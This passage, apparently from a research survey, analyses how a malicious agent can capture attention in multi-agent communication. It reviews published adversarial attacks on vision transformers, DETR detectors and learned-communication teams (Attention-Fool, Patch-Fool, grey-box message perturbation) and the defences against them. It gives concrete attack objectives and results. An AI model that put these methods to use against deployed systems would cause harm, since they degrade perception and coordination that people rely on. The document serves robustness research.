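Under attention, let w now stand for the highest weight that any permitted key can obtain. With that key, the same pair of opposite values moves the aggregated message by 2wB. No other pair does better. If two messages have weights w₁ and w₂, their aggregates differ by

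$$(w_2 - w_1)\,h + w_1 v_1 - w_2 v_2$$

Since h is a weighted average of honest values, its length is at most B too, and the whole expression is at most 2B times the larger of the two weights. So the results are

$$I_{\text{averaging}} = \frac{2B}{N}, \qquad I_{\text{attention}} = 2wB, \qquad \frac{I_{\text{attention}}}{I_{\text{averaging}}} = N w$$

Attention amplifies the sender's influence exactly when the sender can get more than an equal share of the weight. This happens when the exponential of the highest score it can achieve exceeds the mean of the exponentials of the other scores. If the key is unbounded, the sender can bring its weight w arbitrarily close to one, so its influence approaches 2B and the amplification factor approaches N.

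In the three-agent example, with values between −6 and 6, B can put C's aggregated message anywhere from 0 to 4 under averaging. With the capturing key, B can put it anywhere from −4.87 to 5.93, a range 2.7 times as wide. With B's honest key, the range would be 2.94 wide, narrower than under averaging. Because the other two scores are 2 and 0, attention gives B more influence than averaging only if B's score is above 1.43.

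Whether attention amplifies or dilutes a sender's influence depends on the limit on its score. For the table, we assume that the sender's highest possible score is 4, the score for a perfectly aligned key and query of length 4, and that all other scores are zero.

| Team size N | Influence under averaging | Influence under attention | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 B | 1.86 B | 4.7 |
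| 20 | 0.10 B | 1.48 B | 14.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 B | 0.71 B | 35.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 B | 0.10 B | 51.8 |

The sender's influence falls as the team grows, but the amplification factor rises toward e⁴, or about 54.6. Attention may therefore still strongly amplify an attack that weakens in larger teams, like the one Tu and colleagues observed. Measuring the amplification requires running the same attack on a team that averages messages.

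The best-known theoretical result against amplification also concerns dilution. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that changing one of the n symbols in a transformer's input changes its final output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof relies on bounded scores. If every score lies between −A and A, no weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)\,e^{-A}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

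This guarantee is weak for small teams. With A = 4, one message among 20 can get 99.4% of the weight, and the limit drops to one half only at about 2,980 messages. The guarantee also disappears if scores grow with the number of messages. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposes multiplying all scores by log n so that a transformer can still pick out one symbol in a long input. If one message has a score of 2 and 99 others have a score of zero, the first would then get 99% of the weight instead of 6.9%. This would help a large team focus on a single message, whether it is useful or comes from a malicious sender.

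*Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) appears to reach the opposite result. Word sensitivity, which is close to influence as defined here, is the largest change in a layer's output from altering one input vector, divided by the size of the original output. With random weights, the word sensitivity of a fully connected layer falls as one over the square root of n. That of a softmax attention layer does not fall with n, because some change to a single vector makes a constant fraction of the others move nearly all their attention to it. The two theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions. Bombari and Mondelli require the vectors to have more components as n grows and let the altered vector's length increase with the number of components, so the sender's score can rise faster than the ln(N−1) needed for capture.

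They also replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and rescaled the weights to sum to one. In simulations, sensitivity then seemed to fall as n grew. The softmax's exponential explains much of the difference. If 19 honest messages each score 1, a sender needs a score of 6.14 to get 90% of the weight under softmax, but 171 under the ReLU rule. Bombari and Mondelli consider high sensitivity desirable, since one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A teammate needs the same influence over its receivers when it is the only one that can see an approaching car.

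### Small changes to an honest message

An adversary who must stay close to the honest message may be unable to reverse the value or lengthen the key much. What matters then is how fast the aggregated message responds to a slight change. Changing the value by Δv changes the aggregated message by w Δv. For the key, the derivative of the weight with respect to the score is w(1−w), so a small change Δs in the score changes the aggregated message by

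$$w(1-w)(v-h)\,\Delta s = w\,(v-c)\,\Delta s$$

The two sides are equal because v − c is the same as (1−w)(v−h). A change Δk in the key changes the score by q·Δk/√d_k, which gives the two sensitivities:

$$\Delta c \;\approx\; \underbrace{w\,\Delta v}_{\text{through the value}} \;+\; \underbrace{w\,(v-c)\,\frac{q\cdot\Delta k}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{through the key}}$$

The key term approaches zero as the weight w approaches zero or one. When w is near zero, a slight rise in the score still leaves the message with almost no weight. When w is near one, the aggregated message already nearly equals the sender's value, so extra weight barely changes it.

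In the three-agent example, raising B's honest value by 0.1 raises C's aggregated message by 0.024, compared with 0.033 under averaging. Moving B's key by 0.1 in the direction of C's query lowers the message by about 0.06, because B's value is below the aggregate. A small change to the key therefore affects the message more than an equal change to the value, even though the key carries no content.

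If the limit applies to the whole message, the sender can divide it between key and value. The best division gives a combined sensitivity, per unit of distance, of

$$w\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{|v-c|^2\,|q|^2}{d_k}}$$

Under averaging, the sensitivity is 1/N and the key has no effect. The next table uses a team of 20, a query of length 4, and independent values whose 32 entries have mean zero and variance one. The 19 honest messages share the remaining weight equally.

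| Weight of the malicious message | Through the value | Through the key | Combined | Relative to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.53 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 20 |

At a weight of one half, the factor of 31 exceeds the team size of 20. The limit of N applies when the bound is on the length of the value, and the key matters only through the weight it obtains. When the bound covers the whole message, the sender can also use part of it to change the key. At a weight of 0.99, further small changes to the key have almost no effect, but the value passes through nearly undiminished. A sender that receives only a tenth of an equal share of the weight has less influence than under averaging, as long as it cannot change its key by much.

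These figures are accurate only for very small changes. If attention starts out equally shared, moving the key by one full unit moves the aggregated message by 0.44, compared with the 0.28 calculated from the table. The error grows with the size of the change.

Measurements on trained image models suggest that the key may matter less for small changes than the table implies. Lovisotto and colleagues compared, component by component, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights with the part that runs through the values. In most layers of the vision transformers they examined, the median ratio of the first part to the second was around 1:20, which they attribute to the softmax. The ratio comes from a single image and is not the same quantity as in the table, where values are independent by assumption. They also identify a practical problem that would apply to teams, which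 is that an attack that follows the gradient mostly changes the content rather than the weights. If such an attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

### What Lipschitz bounds add

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For one sender under averaging, it is 1/N. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it does have one on any bounded set of inputs, but the known bounds on it grow with the number of inputs and with their length.

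It is tempting to read the theorem as a proof of amplification, but it concerns a different change. In self-attention, each input vector supplies a query as well as a key and a value. Kim and colleagues consider a receiver whose own vector is zero. Its query is then zero, and every message gets the weight 1/N. If that receiver's vector changes slightly, its output changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the other vectors, which can be arbitrarily large. The runaway sensitivity is to the receiver's own state. For a sender facing a fixed query, with all values no longer than B, the sensitivity to the key never exceeds

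$$\frac{B\,|q|}{2\sqrt{d_k}}$$

however long the key is, because w(1−w) is at most one quarter and two values are at most 2B apart.

The theorem does point to another attack, which makes the receiver unstable without capturing it. In a team of 20, the malicious sender can transmit a key of length 40 at a right angle to a query of length 4. If all other scores are zero, its weight is 5%, an equal share. If the receiver's next observation then turns the query 6° toward the key, the weight jumps to 78%, and if it turns the query 6° the other way, the weight falls below 0.1%. Under averaging, a change in the receiver's state would not affect the weights.

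Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, divided by the same square root. If queries and keys also use the same learned matrix, this L2 attention has a Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of inputs, which limits how fast the output can change. The highest possible score is zero, which a key reaches when it equals the query, so a sender can't keep raising its score by lengthening its key. But a sender that can guess the query can still control the output. If the query and 19 honest keys all have length 4, and each honest key is at a right angle to the query, the honest messages score −8. A malicious key equal to the query then gets 99.4% of the weight.

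*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives the bound most relevant to capture. Its derivative contains the two terms derived above and a third for the receiver's own query. For inputs of bounded length, the paper shows that the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer grows at most like √n, and that some inputs reach this rate. This rate arises when a constant fraction of the inputs gives nearly all its attention to the same vector. If all n receivers copy one value, moving that value by a small distance ε moves each of the n outputs by ε, for a total distance of ε√n (the root of the summed squares). Under averaging, each output would move by ε/n, for a total of ε/√n. The first total is n times the second, the same factor as for a sender that has captured every receiver.

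Castin and colleagues then measured the constant in the language model BERT on excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* of up to 100 tokens. It grew roughly with the fourth root of n, so ordinary text stayed well below the worst case. It grew with the square root of n on inputs they constructed from one distinctive vector and n−1 identical ones, of about the same length as real inputs. But they chose every vector in those inputs, whereas a malicious sender can't choose what its honest teammates send. Both measurements also compare only inputs with the same number of vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which can compare inputs with different numbers of vectors and would suit studying what happens when an extra agent joins.

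A low local constant can even be a sign of capture. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that depends on how the weights are distributed. Its softmax factor is largest when two messages have half the weight each, and close to zero when one message has nearly all of it or many messages share it equally. Yudin and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention has a stabilising effect. They also found that penalising this factor during training made image models more robust to adversarial images. In a team, the penalty would be equally low for a receiver that gives 99% of its weight to a malicious sender and one that gives 99% to the right teammate.

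### The premises of the amplification argument

The case that one malicious sender does more damage to a team with attention than to a team that averages rests on five premises:

1. The sender sets its own key.
2. Nothing limits its share of the attention weight.
3. It can find a key that scores highly with its teammates' queries.
4. The receivers' policies act on the aggregated message.
5. Training included no hostile keys, so the receivers have not learned to resist them.

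If values have bounded length, the premises about keys, shares and queries are enough for amplification, because together they allow one sender a weight above 1/N. Showing that this influence leads to damage also requires the premises about policies and training.

In the design of Das and colleagues, the sender sets its key independently of its value. Many other systems restrict this choice. If a receiver computes the weights from its own information, such as the distance to each teammate, no message can affect them. In G2ANet and in ordinary transformers, the key and the value are computed from the same vector. If that vector has at least as many components as the key and value together, and the learned matrices are in general position, an adversary who knows the matrices can still produce any key and value it wants. With a shorter vector, the adversary has to compromise between the attention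 its message receives and the content it sends.

A designer can also cap each message's weight. In a team of 20, a 25% cap would reduce the greatest possible amplification from almost 20 to 5, but receivers could no longer concentrate on one useful teammate. Vijay and colleagues adopted sigmoid weights because TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some of their experiments. Sigmoid weights keep a malicious sender from reducing anyone else's weight, but they do not reduce its influence as defined here. Its weight can still approach one, so with values of length B it can still move the aggregated message by almost 2B. The honest messages remain in the sum, however, and can outweigh the malicious one if there are many of them and they agree.

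The premise about queries may not hold in a team whose queries point in opposed directions or are hard to predict. Attention can then protect a receiver better than averaging can. A message with a score of −4 among 19 others with scores of zero gets a weight of 0.1%, about one fiftieth of its share under averaging. A team that trained with an unreliable member might learn to discount it in this way. But the low weight depends on the sender's key, so discounting works as a defence only if every key the sender can find scores badly.

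Even a malicious sender that receives all the attention weight has a limited effect on what the policy receives. As Kim and colleagues note, the output of attention always lies in the convex hull of its inputs, so the aggregate is at most a copy of the value that sender sent. If that value has to look like an honest one, the policy receives roughly what it would if all the weight were on a single honest teammate. The policy also has its own observation, and may rely on messages very little.

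The factor of N can also overstate the difference in damage because the two rules produce aggregated messages of different sizes. The mean of N independent values of length B typically has a length of only B/√N, and a policy trained on such short vectors has to respond strongly to small differences. Under averaging, one sender's influence of 2B/N is 2/√N of that length, or 0.45 in a team of 20. If attention normally focuses on one teammate, its aggregated message has a length of about B, and capture changes it by up to 2B. This relative change is √20, or about 4.5, times as large as under averaging, instead of 20 times. If attention normally spreads evenly, its aggregated messages are as short as those of averaging, and the full factor of 20 applies.

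Finally, a designer can include hostile keys in training. Receivers could learn to compute shorter queries, which lower the maximum score a key of a given length can reach, or to act on their own observations when a message contradicts them. Ordinary training may already provide some resistance, because agents send each other useless messages before they have learned a code. However, these messages aren't chosen to match the receiver's query, and a receiver trained against one method of choosing keys may still be vulnerable to another. If key length stays unlimited, training also cannot remove a malicious sender's potential influence on the aggregated message. It can only make a capturing key harder to find or the policy less dependent on that message.

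## Attention capture in trained vision transformers

The most direct evidence that one hostile key can attract most of the queries in a trained model comes from image recognition. A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles, turns each into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of attention layers. In each layer every token supplies a query, a key and a value, so each tile is both a sender and a receiver. An extra token, the class token, starts as a learned vector with no information about the image and collects information from the tiles through attention. The model's answer depends on what this token has collected.

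In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues attacked vision transformers with Attention-Fool, in which the adversary controls a single tile, a square of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner, and may choose any pixel values there. In a 224 × 224 image, this patch covers 0.5% of the area and supplies one of 197 tokens. The attack is white-box and adjusts the patch over 250 steps.

### Raising the scores before the softmax

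An ordinary gradient attack changes the pixels in whatever direction increases the model's error. This mostly alters the content of the hostile token, because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues repeated this measurement on 100 images per model and found similar ratios in most layers but larger ones near the end of the network. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the median ratio of the attention-weight gradient to the value gradient was between 0.03 and 0.08 in the first ten layers and 0.25 in the twelfth.

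Suppose the hostile key scores ten points below the best key. If its score rises by one point, its weight goes from at most 0.00005 to at most 0.00012. The model's answer barely changes, so the ordinary loss gives the attack almost no signal to keep going in that direction. Attention-Fool adds a loss on the score itself, which has risen by a full point. For one attention head with n queries, this loss is the average score of the hostile key k:

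$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;=\; \frac{\bar q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here q̄ is the mean of the queries. Maximising the loss turns the hostile key toward this mean, which is also the aim suggested earlier for a malicious sender that cannot see its teammates' states. The attack rescales queries and keys to an average length of one, then computes the loss for every head and layer. It combines these losses with a smooth maximum, so it can concentrate on the heads and layers that are easiest to capture. A second version of the loss uses only the class token's query.

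### Three conditions that ease capture

In the simulated attention layer described earlier, larger projection weights, more dimensions, and uncentred inputs made capture easier. Uncentred inputs have an average far from zero, which separates the queries from the keys. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from a key, so the key can move closer to all of them at once. If queries and keys are mixed together, a key that moves closer to some queries moves away from others.

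Lovisotto and colleagues expect trained vision transformers to meet all three conditions. Keys have many components by design. The normalisation layers before attention shift the tokens by learned amounts, and many implementations add learned shifts to the queries and keys, so the inputs are typically uncentred. To assess the weights, they computed the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, which is the most that product can stretch a vector. The larger this value, the more a small change to one token can alter its score. In ViT-B's first layer, it was 0.80 with random weights and 60.96 after training. In the trained model's sixth layer, it was only 4.83.

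These values show that training makes capture possible with smaller changes, but they do not predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B, a similar model trained with a different recipe, had a larger singular value than ViT-B in all six layers compared, yet it resisted the attack better. One possible reason is that the largest singular value describes only one direction, which the pixels of a single tile may be unable to produce. Another is that the same matrices also stretch the honest keys.

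### How much the attention losses add

The next table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of 1,000 images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. All the attacks use momentum, which smooths the direction of the gradient from step to step. Models marked 384 take images of 384 × 384 pixels, and the patch covers only 0.17% of each image.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary loss | With loss on all queries | With loss on class token |
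|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image can reduce accuracy to zero, but on ViT-T the ordinary loss does this without the attention losses. The attention losses make the largest difference on ViT-B-384. On DeiT-B-384, the class-token loss causes only 11 more errors in 1,000 images, and on DeiT-B the loss on all queries weakens the attack. Better optimisation can also achieve much of the same gain as these losses. On ViT-B, the ordinary attack without momentum left accuracy at 13.5%. Adding the class-token loss lowered it to 2.6%, while adding momentum instead lowered it to 3.1%.

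The advantage mostly disappears in targeted attacks, where the adversary wants one particular wrong answer. With momentum, ordinary patches made ViT-B choose the specified class for 42.7% of images, and patches with the class-token loss did so for 43.6%. Without momentum, adding the class-token loss reduced success from 30.0% to 19.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks may need a different balance between the two losses. An untargeted attack can also fail if the loss is poorly designed. Without rescaling the queries and keys, the loss on all queries left ViT-B's accuracy at 81.6%, almost as high as with no attack.

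*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result by placing the patch on the tile that already attracted the most attention and adding a loss on that tile's total attention weight after the softmax. On DeiT-B, robust accuracy was 24.76% with a random tile, 22.12% with the most-attended tile, and 18.95% once the attention loss was added. This last small gain depended on removing the conflicting parts of the two losses' gradients. Simply adding the losses left accuracy at 63.46%.

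Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, found a comparable conflict in robot policies that generate an action in ten successive steps. A patch optimised against only the first step made the robot fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while a patch optimised against the first three steps made it fail only 77.5%. A combined attack may therefore perform poorly because its objectives conflict rather than because the model is robust.

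The limit on pixel changes also affects which architecture is more robust. With unlimited changes to one tile, Fu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-S to 6.25% and that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to 24.00%. When each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the order reversed, with DeiT-S at 66.83% and ResNet-50 at 51.16%. Attention may therefore be less robust than the alternative against an adversary who can send any message, but more robust against one restricted to small changes. However, the two networks differ in much more than how they combine tokens, so the comparison does not measure amplification.

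### Restoring one token in an object detector

The clearest evidence for capture comes from DETR, a model that finds and labels objects. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of at least 625 tokens, or at least 2,500 in the higher-resolution versions. An encoder then processes the tokens with self-attention, and a decoder reads the result to produce the detections. Lovisotto and colleagues aimed their loss at one token in the first encoder layer and tried to make DETR miss objects anywhere in the image. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the model finds with how accurately it locates them. These are the results on 100 images for patches covering less than 0.64% of the image:

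| DETR version | No attack | Ordinary loss | Both losses | Attention loss only | Both losses, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 | 51.85 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 | 52.92 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 | 48.85 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 | 56.61 |

The attention loss adds much more here than in the classifiers. In all four versions it also does more damage alone than the ordinary loss, even though it doesn't use the model's output. For the last column, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the targeted token with the same token from the clean image and left the rest of the patched input unchanged. This repaired most of the damage. When they did the same after an ordinary attack on R101, mAP rose only from 31.76 to 33.35, so that damage did not come from a single token.

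However, the replaced token supplies a value as well as a key, so this test cannot separate the damage caused by the captured attention from the damage caused by the hostile content. High attention is not necessarily harmful, since a model can work well while some tokens with little useful content receive a lot of it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), vision transformers naturally develop attention sinks in uninformative parts of the background. If designers add register tokens, those tokens become the sinks instead.

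An attacker may also not need to capture every token's attention. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that a patch changes attention most strongly nearby, and argues that object and background tokens differ too much for one patch to attract them all easily. Its attack raises the patch's attention weight only among tokens of the object the patch sits on, and also targets the decoder. It outperformed the best of five earlier methods by up to 18.38%. In a team whose receivers have opposed queries, a malicious sender could likewise target only the receivers whose actions matter most.

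### Deformable attention

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, which avoids comparing every query with every key. Each query uses its own features to choose K locations in the image, typically about four per head, and a weight for each. The output for query q is

$$o_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\; x(p_q + \Delta p_{qk}), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk} = 1$$

where p is the query's reference point, Δp the offset to a chosen location, x the features there and A the weight. A hostile token outside the chosen locations gets a weight of exactly zero, and changing its key cannot help because the formula uses no keys. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that patches designed for ordinary attention remained ineffective against such a detector even when enlarged.

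Another attack changes which locations the queries attend to. A source patch alters the features used to compute the queries' offsets, so that the offsets point to a target patch containing the pattern that disrupts detection. With patches covering less than 0.4% of the image, this attack reduced average precision to 0% on the 40 test images. The detector became harder to attack as its number of attention layers increased.

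Alam and colleagues also attacked a system that combines seven camera views to locate pedestrians. Its deformable attention lets a token in one view read from any of the others, so it is the closest of these image experiments to a team. Placing patches in only some of the cameras reduced detection accuracy to 0%. The patches covered 0.1% of the combined view, which at the sizes used means that about three cameras contained one. In a team, this would correspond to several malicious senders instead of one.

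The attack on deformable attention suggests a limit to one defence considered earlier, in which receivers compute the weights from their own information. If that information includes a hidden state updated by earlier messages, a malicious sender may be able to influence the weights indirectly. Weights based on a receiver's own distance measurements would not have this weakness.

### Disrupting attention without a hostile token

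An adversary can also disrupt attention without drawing it to any particular token. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, changed the whole image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel to push the attention scores of object tokens toward a chosen pattern. They tried making all scores equal, reversing their order, shuffling them, and moving the highest score to the least-attended token. On 5,000 images, each pattern reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 mAP to below 3, while random changes of the same size left it at 39.9.

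Equal scores were the most effective, reducing mAP to 0.97. Applying the same target to the attention weights instead left mAP at 7.96, which also supports placing losses before the softmax. On DINO-Swin-L, a detector with deformable attention, reversing the order worked best, reducing mAP from 56.8 to 1.44. Shuffling was weaker than an earlier attack on the detector's output, reducing mAP to 9.22 compared with 7.3.

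When all scores are equal, attention simply averages the values. Forcing a model trained with attention to average therefore appears to be at least as harmful as misdirecting its attention. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, but their experiments do not fully isolate the effect of that structure. Changing the pixels changes the values as well as the attention weights, and none of their tests kept the corrupted weights while restoring the clean values.

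*PatchGuard* (2025), a study of anomaly detection, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that attention concentrated on a few tokens is easier to attack because a smaller change can shift the output. It reports less damage when last-layer attention was more widely spread. Yudin and colleagues, as noted earlier, found that concentrated attention can stabilise a model. These findings need not conflict with the damage from equal scores, since a model whose attention is naturally spread out has learned to use it that way. For a team, they suggest that switching a trained attention mechanism to averaging after detecting an attack could itself cause failures. A designer who wants averaging as a fallback should train the agents with it.

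One malicious sender cannot make all the scores equal in a single round, because it controls neither the honest keys nor the receiver's query. The image attack is closer to one in which an adversary can slightly alter every message. Over several rounds, a malicious sender could try to change the receiver's hidden state so that the receiver's next query is close to zero, which would make the weights nearly equal.

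### From image patches to messages

A malicious teammate controls its key more directly than an attacker who alters an image patch. The image attacker can change the key only through pixels with a limited range, and the same token also determines the value. In TarMAC, the sender can transmit any key and value. Large projection weights and high dimension helped the image attacks by magnifying a limited change to the input. A sender that chooses its key freely does not need this magnification. The separation of queries from keys matters most for such a sender.

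A team also has far fewer competing messages than a vision transformer has tokens. If all other scores are zero, a token needs a score of 7.48 to get 90% of the attention among 197 tokens and 10.02 among 2,500, compared with the 5.14 calculated earlier for a team of 20.

The image attacks are easier in other ways. The adversary can test a patch repeatedly against the model before using it, while a malicious sender has to guess its teammates' queries. Vision transformers also offer more places to attack. ViT-B has twelve attention layers with several heads each, while TarMAC has one set of attention weights per receiver and rarely more than two rounds of communication. The choice of layer can matter a lot. When Lovisotto and colleagues applied their attention loss to a single layer of ViT-B, the model's accuracy ranged from 0.0% when they targeted the first layer to 39.1% when they targeted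 the second.

The receivers also differ. The class token gets all its information about the image through attention, so capturing that attention can cut off all useful information, whereas an agent also has its own observation.

The token-replacement test could be adapted to measure these effects in a team. A researcher could run the same episodes with a malicious key and value, then with only the honest key restored, and then with only the honest value restored. Because TarMAC sends keys and values separately, this would distinguish damage caused by captured attention from damage caused by hostile content, which the DETR experiment could not do.

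## Attacks on reinforcement-learning teams that use learned communication

Researchers who attack reinforcement-learning teams usually measure how much reward or success a team loses when an adversary alters its messages. This measure combines the effects of captured attention and hostile content, and several of the attacked teams don't use attention at all. The results still show how much damage an adversary can do through messages alone.

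### A learned attack on TarMAC and CommNet

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2022, reports an attack on TarMAC. The researchers trained each team normally, then picked one agent at random and gave it a second network. This network takes the agent's past observations, the messages it has received and the message it is about to send, and produces a hostile vector that the agent combines with its honest message. The agent still chooses actions with its old policy, so it is malicious only in what it sends. The second network learns by trial and error, with the negative of the team's reward as its own. The attack therefore doesn't require the receivers' parameters, but it does require many practice episodes with the team.

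The attacker's objective includes a penalty on the squared distance between the honest message and the message sent, which is meant to make the attack harder to notice. The penalty weight is only 0.001, so the restriction is loose. If the objective uses rewards at their original scale, moving a message by a distance of 10 lowers the attacker's objective by 0.1, while one collision on the traffic junction raises it by 10. When the researchers plotted messages from a StarCraft II team, the altered ones were quite different from the originals.

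These are TarMAC's success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs:

| Traffic junction | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, with message filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, up to 5 cars | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 4.68 | 96.41 ± 1.38 |
| Hard, up to 20 cars | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 88.75 ± 7.29 | 93.23 ± 8.11 |

On the easy junction, the attack raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 12.8%. On the hard junction, the average success rate also fell, but the interval under attack, about 81% to 96%, includes the clean score. The drop was 6.6 percentage points smaller in the larger team, as dilution would predict, but this is within the combined margin of about 8.7 points, so the data do not establish a difference.

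The researchers attacked CommNet, which averages messages, on a different task. Three predators search a 7 × 7 grid for six prey, and at least two predators must be close to a prey and act together to catch it. The attack reduced the team's return, its total reward over an episode, by 40% in the basic version and by 33% in a version that penalises failed catches. At the start of the attack's training, when the hostile vectors were little more than random noise, the return did not fall noticeably.

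CommNet's loss of a third or more of its return and TarMAC's loss of at most 13 percentage points of its success rate are not enough to conclude that averaging is the more fragile rule, because mistakes affect the two measures differently. A traffic run fails completely if any two cars collide, while a predator team loses a little return with every prey it misses. The researchers also stopped training the CommNet attack once the return had fallen to preset thresholds of 23 and 20, so the losses of 40% and 33% partly reflect where they chose to stop.

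Team size also differs. In a team of three, one sender supplies a third of the average, or half if the receiver leaves out its own message. On the hard junction, an equal share can be as small as a twentieth.

The paper also reports no attention weights. TarMAC may have lost little because the malicious sender never captured much attention, or because it did but the cars relied on their own view of the road. The attack can change the whole message, which in TarMAC includes the key, but trial and error gives little guidance toward a key that captures attention, just as the ordinary loss gave little in the image attacks. TarMAC's modest losses are therefore weak evidence that its attention is hard to capture.

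To compare the rules fairly, researchers would train the same team on the same task once with each, continue each attack until it stopped improving, and record the malicious sender's weight at every step.

The message filter in the table uses a detector to estimate which messages are hostile and a second network to reconstruct those messages before the team's communication rule combines them. Because the filter comes before the softmax, it could in principle remove a capturing key. Other defences, including ADMAC and a method based on Gaussian processes, instead change how much weight a receiver gives each sender.

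The filter is vulnerable to an adaptive adversary. When the researchers froze the filter and retrained the attack on CommNet, the return fell again, by around 30% and 20% in the two versions of the task. They then trained the filter against a growing collection of attacks. This improved the average return of all the attacked teams, though TarMAC's rose only from −4.24 to −4.08 on the easy junction and from −9.80 to −9.33 on the hard one.

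### Graph attention and gated averaging on the same roads

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, Parada and Angeloudis attacked two communication methods on the same tasks, which comes closer to a fair comparison. The first, IC3Net, in its original form uses a gate to decide whether each agent sends messages, and averages the messages that are sent. The second, MAGIC (Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication), builds a changing graph of who communicates with whom and uses attention to combine the messages. Simulated vehicles had to avoid collisions and reach their destinations. The adversary could change each entry of a message by a limited amount, and used gradients to find changes that made the worst actions more likely.

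Both methods succeeded in more than 99% of test episodes before the attack. These are their success rates in per cent when they first met it, without any retraining:

| Scenario | IC3Net | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 75.5 ± 8.5 | 90.83 ± 6.4 |
| Intersection | 34.0 ± 12.45 | 52.04 ± 25.3 |
| Lane merging | 32.5 ± 9.5 | 84.0 ± 12.8 |

The team with attention did better in all three scenarios, although the ranges overlap at the intersection. When both methods trained under attack, MAGIC recovered its earlier performance in all three scenarios, but IC3Net did so in only one. These results count against the claim that attention generally makes a team more vulnerable, but they don't show why MAGIC did better. MAGIC can drop links, which may have protected it more than its attention weights did. The limit on message changes may also have favoured it. If a sender has little weight and can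 change its key only slightly, it has less influence under attention than under averaging.

The timing of the attack also complicates the comparison. The adversary altered messages only when the gap between the probabilities of an agent's most and least likely actions exceeded a threshold. A method that produces more decisive agents would therefore face more attacks, so the two teams may not have received the same number of hostile messages.

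Parada and Angeloudis also increased the number of attackers among eight vehicles at the intersection from one to five. IC3Net's success rate fell from 25.6% to 3.8%, while MAGIC's stayed between 41% and 46%. A decline like IC3Net's is expected with averaging, because each additional attacker adds its own share to the mean. MAGIC's steady success rate has at least two possible explanations: its vehicles may have managed some episodes without useful messages, or the first attacker may have received so much attention that little was left for the others. The attention weights could distinguish between these explanations, but Parada and Angeloudis do not report them. MAGIC's results also varied by as much as ±28 percentage points, which could hide a moderate decline.

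### What access to the shared network adds

Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the adversary can read the network of the agent it controls but not its teammates' observations. They call this a grey-box attack. In a team with shared parameters, an adversary who has extracted one robot's software is in this position.

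The malicious agent designs its attack against its own network, on the assumption that whatever misleads this network will also mislead a teammate with the same one. It takes the messages it received one step earlier and computes how each would have to change to make its own best action less likely. It then averages these changes over the senders, keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies by 0.3 and adds the result to its outgoing message.

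Ma and Li tested the attack on CommNet with two agents looking for a stationary prey on a 3 × 3 grid. The success rate fell from 100% to 72.82%. The trial-and-error attack from *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, under the same limit on message changes, reduced it only to 97.97%. On this small task, the attack that used knowledge of the network did much more damage than the one learned through practice. The TarMAC results above may therefore understate how much damage an adversary with the shared parameters could do.

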